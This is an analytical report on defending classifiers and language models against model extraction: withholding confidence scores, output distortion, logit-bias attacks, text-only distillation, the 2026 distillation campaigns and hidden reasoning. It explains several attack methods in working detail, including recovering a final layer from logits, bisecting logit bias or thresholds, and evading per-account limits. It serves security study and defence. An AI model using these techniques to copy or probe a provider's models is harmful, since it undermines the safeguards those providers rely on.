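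A second weakness is that attackers can open more accounts. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, fills each new account's window with features from the training set so that honest customers get correct answers from the start, but an attacker's first queries also get correct answers. If each account received 16 correct answers before the service flagged it, collecting 50,000 labels would take 3,125 accounts, and the 8 million that Sanyal and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 would take 500,000. The extended version also corrects for general differences between customers' images and the training set. In its tests, the target lost up to 0.37 points of accuracy.

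### Changing the model itself

An operator can also train the target so that its answers are less useful for copying. Guo and colleagues' method, InI, trains a practice copy alongside the target. It adjusts the target so that training on the target's scores would move the copy's weights in the wrong direction, much as MAD does. It also makes the target's answers to unrelated images contribute as little as possible to the copy's training. All the extra work happens during training, so the finished model answers as fast as an ordinary one.

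Guo and colleagues tested InI with both labels and scores. In the table, the target is a CIFAR-100 model and the attacker sends 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Defence | Accuracy of the target | Copy from scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 50.9% | 27.4% |
| MAD | 75.4% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 75.0% | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| InI | 75.5% | 9.7% | 22.0% |

Against InI, the attacker did more than twice as well by discarding the scores. InI would have looked like the best defence here in a test that used only scores, but an attacker who knew to discard them would get at least 22.0%. InI still lowered the label-only result by about five points, because retraining the model also changes the labels it gives to unfamiliar images. MAD changed some labels in this test too, which is why the target's accuracy fell.

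Another way to change the model is to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to certain inputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites a 2025 study in which planting a backdoor made later extraction less effective.

InI and the methods that return wrong labels all assume that attackers send unfamiliar inputs. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that this is becoming less realistic because companies now train many models on broad public data that attackers can also obtain. Their method trains a replacement for the target to match the original on the training images and to disagree with a simulated attacker's copy on altered versions of those images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. It does not try to recognise attackers. The operator trains three replacements with different architectures and averages their probabilities.

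Cheng and colleagues used Sanyal and colleagues' label-only attack, with its original query budgets, to compare this defence with others. ACT and DNF are two other recent defences.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 target | CIFAR-10 copy | CIFAR-100 target | CIFAR-100 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
| Random noise | 94.0% | 84.0% | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| MAD | 94.6% | 84.1% | 75.4% | 71.8% |
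| ACT | 94.3% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 55.4% |
| DNF | 94.3% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 53.0% |
| MISLEADER | 95.5% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 55.8% |

Random noise and MAD, which mainly alter the scores, lowered the label-only copy's accuracy by less than one point. MISLEADER lowered it by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100, although DNF and ACT did slightly better on CIFAR-100. Like InI, MISLEADER looked stronger against an attack that relied on scores. The accuracy of that attack's CIFAR-10 copy fell from 87.4% to 40.7%, even though the attack was allowed 20 million queries.

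MISLEADER's target was also more accurate than the original, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to combining several models. An operator could get much of that gain by combining models without the defence. The service has to run three networks for every query. Cheng and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

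## What honest users lose without confidence scores

Defences that preserve approximate scores are worth their extra risk only if customers use the scores. Tang and colleagues chose distortion as a general measure of what customers lose because each use of the scores would otherwise need its own measure. But distortion can be a poor guide to how well the scores support customers' decisions. ModelGuard-S stays within its distortion limit when it returns the same scores for both cat photographs, but a customer who wants a person to check doubtful pictures can't tell which one to check. The fourth premise, that honest users can do without the scores, therefore has to be tested separately for each use.

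### Uses that need only a label

An email filter delivers or blocks a message, and the recipient has no use for the score behind that choice. Exposing the score can help an attacker. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from MITRE's catalogue, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter in 2019 and used it to write malicious emails that got favourable scores and went undetected by the real filter. MITRE warns that attackers may also find such scores in logs.

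Other customers want to make the final decision themselves. Version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA, which websites use to keep out bots, returns only whether a visitor passed. Version 3 returns a score between 0 and 1, so a website can let a visitor with a middling score read its articles but require more proof before a purchase.

| Use | What a customer can do with labels alone | What the customer loses |
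|---|---|---|
| Blocking spam or sorting photographs | Act on the label | Little |
| Setting a threshold to suit their own costs | Accept the operator's threshold | The choice of threshold |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Choose cases at random or by label | Most of the benefit |
| Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Run a separate detector | The model's own warning |
| Combining several models | Take a vote | How sure each model was |
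| Auditing | Compare error rates between groups | Any test of the scores |

### Errors with different costs

Suppose a shop uses a service that classifies card payments as honest or fraudulent. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs the shop $95, and blocking an honest one costs $5. The shop should block a payment if its probability of fraud exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 5 ÷ (5 + 95) = 0.05

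A payment with a 20% probability of fraud costs $19 on average if the shop lets it through and $4 if the shop blocks it. A label-only service with a threshold of 0.5 would label this payment honest, so the shop would have no reason to block it.

The operator could let each customer choose a threshold, but this would expose the scores again. An attacker could find a payment's score to within 0.01 from seven labels by bisecting the threshold. If the operator instead agrees a threshold with each customer and rarely changes it, the labels reveal much less. This suits a shop with stable costs, but not one that wants to treat a $10 payment differently from a $10,000 one.

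### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

In selective prediction, a model's answer is used only if its confidence is above a threshold, and a person or another system handles the remaining cases. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases. Its confidence is above the threshold for 900, of which it gets 2% wrong, and below it for the other 100, of which it gets 30% wrong, for a total of 18 + 30 = 48 errors. The customer can afford to have a person review 100 cases.

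| Cases reviewed | Errors left if the reviewer is always right | Errors left if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| 100 at random | 43 | 53 |
| The 100 doubtful ones | 18 | 28 |

A perfect reviewer who uses confidence scores to choose which cases to check removes 30 errors. If the customer gets only labels, they have to choose cases at random, so the same number of reviews removes about five errors, and removing 30 would take about 625 reviews. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, random review adds more errors than it removes, because the model is wrong on only 4.8% of cases overall.

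Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the language model Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the confidence. They also had 475 people judge the same sentences and took a majority vote.

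| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| People for the 280 sentences with AI confidence of 62% or less, AI for the rest | 89.3% |
| The same division, with people also seeing the evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The gain depended on the confidence levels. Judging from the figures, sending people 280 random sentences instead would have given an overall accuracy of about 86.7%, lower than the AI's alone. The gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on these.

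A customer of a label-only classifier couldn't measure the model's confidence by repeating a query. Querying altered copies of the input, as in the smoothing attack, would cost extra, and a monitoring system might flag it as an attack.

A customer who later learns the right answers can record how often each label is wrong and use those error rates as a simpler substitute for confidence scores. If 20% of "fox" labels turn out to be wrong but only 1% of "cat" labels, the customer can send every "fox" label to a reviewer.

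If a person already reviews every case, their own doubts can also help. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an algorithm with dermatologists, who rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless lesions diagnosed correctly. Where the dermatologists were least confident, the algorithm scored 75.4% and they scored 50.8%. Where they were most confident, the algorithm scored 82.0% and they scored 89.9%. A clinic could therefore rely on the algorithm's label when the doctor is unsure, without seeing a score. But the algorithm's confidence was only weakly correlated with the dermatologists', so a doctor's doubts don't show which of the algorithm's answers are doubtful.

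### How people respond to a displayed score

Software can use confidence scores to choose which cases a person should review. The evidence that it helps to show reviewers the scores as well is much weaker.

The answer alone can be useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a difficult task right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. With an explanation added, they got 48.8%. They still did far worse than the AI, whose past accuracy was about 76%, so they must often have rejected correct answers. A trustworthy score might have helped them decide when to accept the AI's answer.

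Studies suggest that showing confidence scores changes users' trust more readily than their accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance, but was not enough to improve the decisions that people and model made together. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which people made more accurate decisions when researchers presented models as more confident than they were.

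Low AI confidence can make people more careful. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that it made clinicians diagnosing breast cancer trust the system less, agree with it less and take longer over each diagnosis. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found a less welcome effect, in which participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence over 120 decisions. Some of this shift remained when they later worked alone. Immediate feedback reduced the shift.

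Jain and colleagues directly tested the effect of showing confidence by giving separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 doubtful sentences, raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence did worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong, even though the confidence shown for these sentences never exceeded 62%. This drop was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the drop for raters who saw only the verdict was not (p above 0.054). The small difference between these results doesn't prove that showing the confidence caused harm, but there is no sign that seeing it helped raters avoid the AI's mistakes.

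Raters did best when they saw search results and quoted evidence without a verdict or a score. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not significantly change it when the AI was wrong. The most accurate system in the experiment therefore used confidence to choose which cases raters judged, but did not show it to them.

Showing a reviewer the two most likely answers can also mislead them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers for 122 low-confidence questions. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

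### Unfamiliar inputs, combined models and audits

The bird classifier's score of 0.14 for "Anna hummingbird" warns that the photograph may be unlike its training images. A customer who sees the score can discard the answer, but one who sees only the label has no sign that it is doubtful. OWASP lists a threshold on the model's confidence as one way to spot unfamiliar inputs. The operator can apply this check without returning any scores, but must then tell the customer when an input fails.

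Customers who combine several models lose less, because they can still take a majority vote on the labels. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Averaging the probabilities can sometimes be better than voting. Suppose two models give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05, with "dog" as the only alternative. A vote gives "cat", but the average probability for "cat" is 0.38, so averaging gives "dog", which is the better answer if the third model's confidence is justified.

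An auditor with labels and the true outcomes can test for some kinds of bias, such as a lender's model wrongly rejecting 12% of good applicants from one group and 5% from another. But this data doesn't show whether a score means the same thing for both groups. If 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay their loans in one group but only 70% do in the other, the model overestimates the second group's chance of repaying. An auditor who sees only "approve" for all these applicants can't detect the problem until the errors are large enough to change the labels. The operator can solve this by giving scores to the auditor but not to ordinary customers.

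### When the scores are wrong

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Many models are overconfident. If only 85% of a model's predictions with a score of 0.97 are correct, a customer who trusts the score expects 3 errors in 100 and gets 15. This customer might be better off without the score, so honest users sometimes lose less than it seems when a service withholds scores.

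The objection is weaker for customers who test the scores. They can compare past scores with known outcomes and correct the overconfidence by dividing the logits by a temperature, which they can't do if they receive only labels. In a two-class model, for example, a score of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of 3.48 between the logits. Dividing by a temperature of 2 reduces the gap to 1.74 and the score to 0.85.

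Choosing cases for review requires scores in the right order, but they needn't be calibrated. Suppose the model in the earlier example gives its 900 confident cases 0.999 and its 100 doubtful ones 0.97. A score of 0.97 is far too high for cases with 30% errors, but the customer can still send the 100 lowest-scoring cases to a reviewer and cut the errors from 48 to 18. If the model gives both groups 0.99, the scores don't help the customer choose cases, so nothing is lost for this purpose by removing them. The shop that blocks payments scored above 0.05 does need calibrated scores, because its threshold is based on actual costs and probabilities.

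Jain and colleagues had an unusually good measure of confidence. It was fairly well calibrated, and as the AI's confidence dropped, human accuracy fell less than the AI's. Referral would have helped much less if people had struggled with the same sentences as the AI.

### "Not sure" answers, bands and vetted customers

An operator can restore some uses without returning full scores. The simplest way is to answer "not sure" when the top probability is below a fixed threshold. In the example with 1,000 cases, this gives the customer the full benefit of referral. It also flags many unfamiliar inputs.

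A "not sure" answer reveals where the top probability crosses the threshold. In a two-class model like σ(4x − 1), an attacker who knows the threshold can then calculate the scale of the logits, just as they could if the service let customers adjust the threshold for "yes".

An answer that withholds the label helps an attacker training a substitute model to identify inputs near the decision boundary, but it gives them no label to train on. An attacker whose images mostly show things the model was never trained to recognise would get no label for many of their queries.

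Coarse confidence bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high", let customers treat cases in more than two ways. Google's SafeSearch, which screens images for violent or sexual content, returns one of five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely". More bands are more useful to customers but also reveal more to attackers. Three bands add at most 1.6 bits to each label, but every edge between bands gives an attacker another boundary to follow. Someone altering a cat photograph would see "high" change to "medium" well before the label changed, and would learn which alterations were working while the picture was still close to the original.

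An operator can also reserve scores for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anonymous attackers then learn no more than they would from the restricted service. OWASP recommends matching access to each user's risk profile, and suggests identity checks to make it harder to open many accounts. Google has similarly offered only four of reCAPTCHA's eleven score levels to customers without a billing account. A dishonest customer who passes the checks still gets the scores, as does anyone who steals a vetted customer's password, so the operator still needs query limits and monitoring for these accounts.

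### Official guidance and legal duties

Current guidance mostly makes the defence depend on what customers need. MITRE advises operators of predictive models, in the July 2026 version of its catalogue, to "limit outputs to those required by the application". Depending on the use, this can mean withholding or coarsening scores, logits, class rankings or even labels. MITRE also recommends limiting queries by user, account key, organisation or device, but notes that these limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or that run on a model the attacker already has.

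OWASP asks operators to check that obscuring confidence doesn't make the system unacceptably worse at its job, and to test how much it reduces the risk. It compares the measure to gradient masking, which it calls a fragile defence if used alone. It also allows the company that built the model to ask the company that deploys it to hide the scores. A hospital could then receive scores from its supplier and decide which staff or patients see them.

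In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST suggests defending against model extraction by limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones and designing systems that leak less through side channels such as electromagnetic emissions. It does not list withholding scores, and it warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around the measures it does list. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes "information output filtering" as one of many possible controls but does not yet say how it would apply to scores. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, has drafted a requirement to limit how specific and precise a model's outputs are, citing both MITRE and OWASP.

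Some laws limit how much an operator can withhold. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that rejects someone because of a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that counted against them. A credit-scoring service that supplies such lenders therefore can't return only "approve" or "reject".

European law is less specific about numbers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a woman refused a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must show how the system actually used her personal data. Neither a bare label nor a probability of 0.62 does that. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret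 their output. It doesn't require a confidence score for each prediction, so a supplier might comply by providing labels, clear instructions and published error rates. A company that has to keep records of its decisions can store the scores without returning them, provided it protects the logs.

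## Language models that return text without probabilities

A language model is also a classifier, and its labels are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, as in the cat example, and chooses one token to add to the text. A service that returns only the text is therefore the closest equivalent of a label-only service. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, while the full score vector contains 99,999 free numbers.

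Returning text without probabilities is only partly comparable to returning a classifier's top label. Services often sample tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, so an attacker can estimate the probabilities by repeating a query. Each answer also contains many tokens, and each token is a label for a different input, which is the prompt plus all the text before that token. A thousand answers of 500 tokens therefore give an attacker half a million labels.

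The most important difference from returning only a label is that the text itself is what the copier wants. An essay or a working program is valuable in itself, and it can also be used directly to train another language model. Withholding probabilities can hide facts about the model's weights, but the service still has to return the text that the copier needs.

### What token probabilities revealed

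In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities to recover the final layer of commercial language models. This layer multiplies the hidden state, a list of internal numbers, by a matrix of weights to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary independently. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

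Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and its logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt gives logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0, and another gives 3, 1, 4 and 5. A third gives 4, 3, 7 and 5, which is the sum of the other two. Every new list of logits is a weighted sum of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two numbers.

The same method works on real models, but because of rounding errors, the attacker has to look for a sharp drop in the size of the remaining variation instead of an exact zero. Carlini and colleagues' estimates of the hidden state's length were within one of the true value for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

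An attacker can also recover the final layer's weights from the lists of logits, but only up to an unknown mixing of the hidden values. No query can detect this mixing, just as no query can detect doubled weights in a ReLU network when halved weights in the next layer offset them.

| OpenAI model | What the attack recovers | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada and babbage | The whole final layer, with hidden states of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers | Under $20 |
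| gpt-3.5-turbo | The length of the hidden state | Under $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | The whole final layer (estimate, not carried out) | Under $2,000 |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the length of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden vectors, but the researchers did not publish that length. The attack recovers only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. According to the web summary of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the method probably can't be extended directly to earlier layers, because it depends on the last step being linear. The boundary-following attacks on small ReLU networks don't help with earlier layers either, because they need to make tiny changes to inputs, which is impossible with tokens, and they can't handle components such as attention.

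### Adjustable token scores

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens before softmax. Customers can use this control, called logit bias, to ban a word or restrict an answer to "yes" or "no".

An attacker could bring any token into the top five by adding a bias to its logit. Suppose a model chooses between "cat", "dog" and "fox" with the logits from the first cat photograph, 3.0, 2.5 and −1.0, and the service shows only the top two, so "fox" is missing. If the attacker adds 10 to the logit for "fox", it comes first, and its log-probability exceeds that of "cat" by 6. Subtracting the added 10 gives −4, the gap between the two original logits. With five visible tokens, Carlini and colleagues could measure four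 gaps per query, using the top token as a fixed reference.

The control can expose the probabilities even if the service shows only the top token. The attacker adds different amounts to the score of "fox" and sees when the answer changes. If adding 3.9 still gives "cat" and adding 4.1 gives "fox", the gap between their scores is about 4. Lowering the score of "cat" would reveal its gap to "dog" in the same way, since the answer changes once the reduction exceeds 0.5. With both gaps, the attacker can calculate all three probabilities. Letting customers move the threshold for "yes" similarly exposed the scale of the logits in the two-class example.

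Withholding the probabilities still forces an attacker to make more queries. Bisecting between 0 and 100 takes 14 queries to find one gap to within 0.01, while a service that shows the top five log-probabilities reveals four gaps in one query. With this simple method, an attacker needs 56 times as many queries against a text-only service with an unrestricted score control. Because the gaps can still be measured, an operator who wants to hide the probabilities has to restrict the control as well.

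### How providers responded

The researchers had known of the mathematical idea since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the providers that December. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its service was not vulnerable.

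Some providers continued to return probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Twenty log-probabilities from a single query were enough to identify the number format in which each model stored its logits.

The method works because softmax shifts all the logits by the same amount. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.25, and the service returns log-probabilities of −0.56, −1.31 and −2.06. Adding 0.06 to each gives −0.50, −1.25 and −2.00, which all fit the format. Unrelated numbers would rarely all fit after a single shift. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. Learning the format reveals much less than extracting a whole layer, but an attacker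 needs only the returned log-probabilities and no control over the scores.

These models are now several generations old, and providers may return different information for their newest ones. For models that reason before answering, the more prominent restriction is on text. OpenAI's developer service shows customers only a summary of such a model's reasoning, according to the Chinese technology report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026).

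### Training a copy on text

An attacker can imitate a language model by sending it prompts and training another model to produce its answers. This is like training a substitute classifier on labels. Each token in an answer serves as the correct class for its position, so the attacker needs no probabilities.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six such attacks. The target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the substitute started as a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The attacker saw only text and could send 1,000 queries. The researchers measured accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also scored how similar the substitute's open-ended answers were to the target's, on a scale where unrelated texts get about 0 and identical texts get 1.

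| Attack | What the substitute learns from | Average accuracy | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, with the target's preferred to the substitute's | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the solution, taken out of each answer | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Full answers, including answers to follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
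| LoRD | The target's answers and the substitute's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | A second network's judgement of the substitute's answers | 55.8% | 0.148 |

The simplest attack, SeqKD, did as well as any on accuracy, so an attacker doesn't need an elaborate training method to compensate for the missing probabilities. Model Leeching produced a copy that was as accurate as SeqKD's but whose text was very different from the target's, so a copy of a language model can also be useful without having high fidelity.

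The accuracies don't measure how much the substitute learned, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could already answer many of these questions. The gain on these tests appears to have been small, since SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same whether the attacker collected 100 answers or 10,000, and SODA's rose only slightly. At 10,000 answers, the output of both became much more repetitive and less like the target's. The benchmark shows that text-only training is easy to carry out, but it is weak evidence that a few thousand answers transfer much general ability.

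Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences on a different pair of models. A service that returns only text has no scores to distort, so it can change its output only by changing the words that customers read. One defence that does this, Trace Rewriting, reduced the copies' performance modestly but fairly consistently. Another, ADS, weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA.

Detecting the attacker's prompts was no more reliable. Two detectors recognised the generated questions that QEDKS sends. SeqKD takes its prompts from public collections of ordinary questions, and the detectors could hardly distinguish these from honest users' prompts.

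Some operators hide a statistical signal in the text to help them recognise a model later trained on it, but training often erased the signal. An attacker can also try to remove it by translating the answers into French and back, but this damages the training data. Against one such defence, it lowered the copied model's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Companies complain of copying on a scale thousands of times larger than these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic objected to companies using it on Claude without permission.

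| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |

The companies wanted good answers to train their models on, or tasks for the models to practise, and neither requires token probabilities. Each token in an answer counts as a label, so if answers averaged 500 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 8 billion labels.

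The campaigns also show that per-account limits achieve little. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. At the limit of 5,000 queries a day used in earlier examples, the 24,000 accounts could together send 16 million queries in just over three hours. Anthropic reported that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

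Google counted over 100,000 requests in one attempt to copy its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies copying American models. The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused, and allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They describe this copying as the core of the companies' development strategy.

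eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September as lacking a factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. How much the copying helps is also disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that data from a leading model can bring a large and rapid improvement in an area where a company lacks its own training methods, but that most distillation is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data. The number of exchanges indicates how much text a company collected, but is a poor measure of how much its model improved.

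The agencies' three main recommendations are that companies detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers. None of the three concerns token probabilities. When a service alters its answers, a customer it wrongly suspects gets worse ones without knowing it, as with the random labels that some classifier defences return.

### Withholding the model's reasoning

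Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning and show a summary instead. This withholds the reasoning tokens themselves rather than just their probabilities, so it is more like a classifier leaving some queries unanswered than one returning a label without its score.

Hidden reasoning is useful to someone copying a model because it shows how the model reached its answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, a student model trained only on that number gets no example of the calculation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes copying written reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

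*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models from the same starting model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers can see. After training on coding and defensive security tasks, the students given the exact reasoning did better. This result supports withholding reasoning, but Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that students could still substantially improve their reasoning when the target showed only answers and brief summaries.

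OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 attempt by copiers to obtain the hidden text. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence for the link. It banned the accounts, tightened sign-up checks and fixed the flaw the users had exploited.

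Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure for reasoning, a 10- to 100-fold fall in tokens extracted. In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract reasoning in its internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

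Anthropic estimated how much text real copiers were still obtaining, and that estimate depends on its ability to recognise them. OpenAI measured success in its own tests, so the rate could be higher for attacks they didn't include. If the 0.2% applied to real attempts, a copier would need about 500 attempts for each success instead of two. That would be a much larger obstacle than withholding probabilities is for someone who only wants the text, but copiers can still train on every answer the model gives.

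Both companies justify these measures partly on safety grounds. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats unauthorised copying as a safety issue, and Anthropic warns that copied models can gain dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity without safeguards comparable to those of the original models.

Some customers object to losing the reasoning. O'Shei points out that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what a model did in a long automated task. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that a task is going wrong. Without it, a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices, perhaps until after it has done something destructive. Like a classifier's confidence score, the reasoning helps these customers decide when to intervene.

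The safeguards can also affect customers who never wanted to see the reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's detectors, but notes that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests it blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, a business that sends a million legitimate requests would have about 1,000 blocked.
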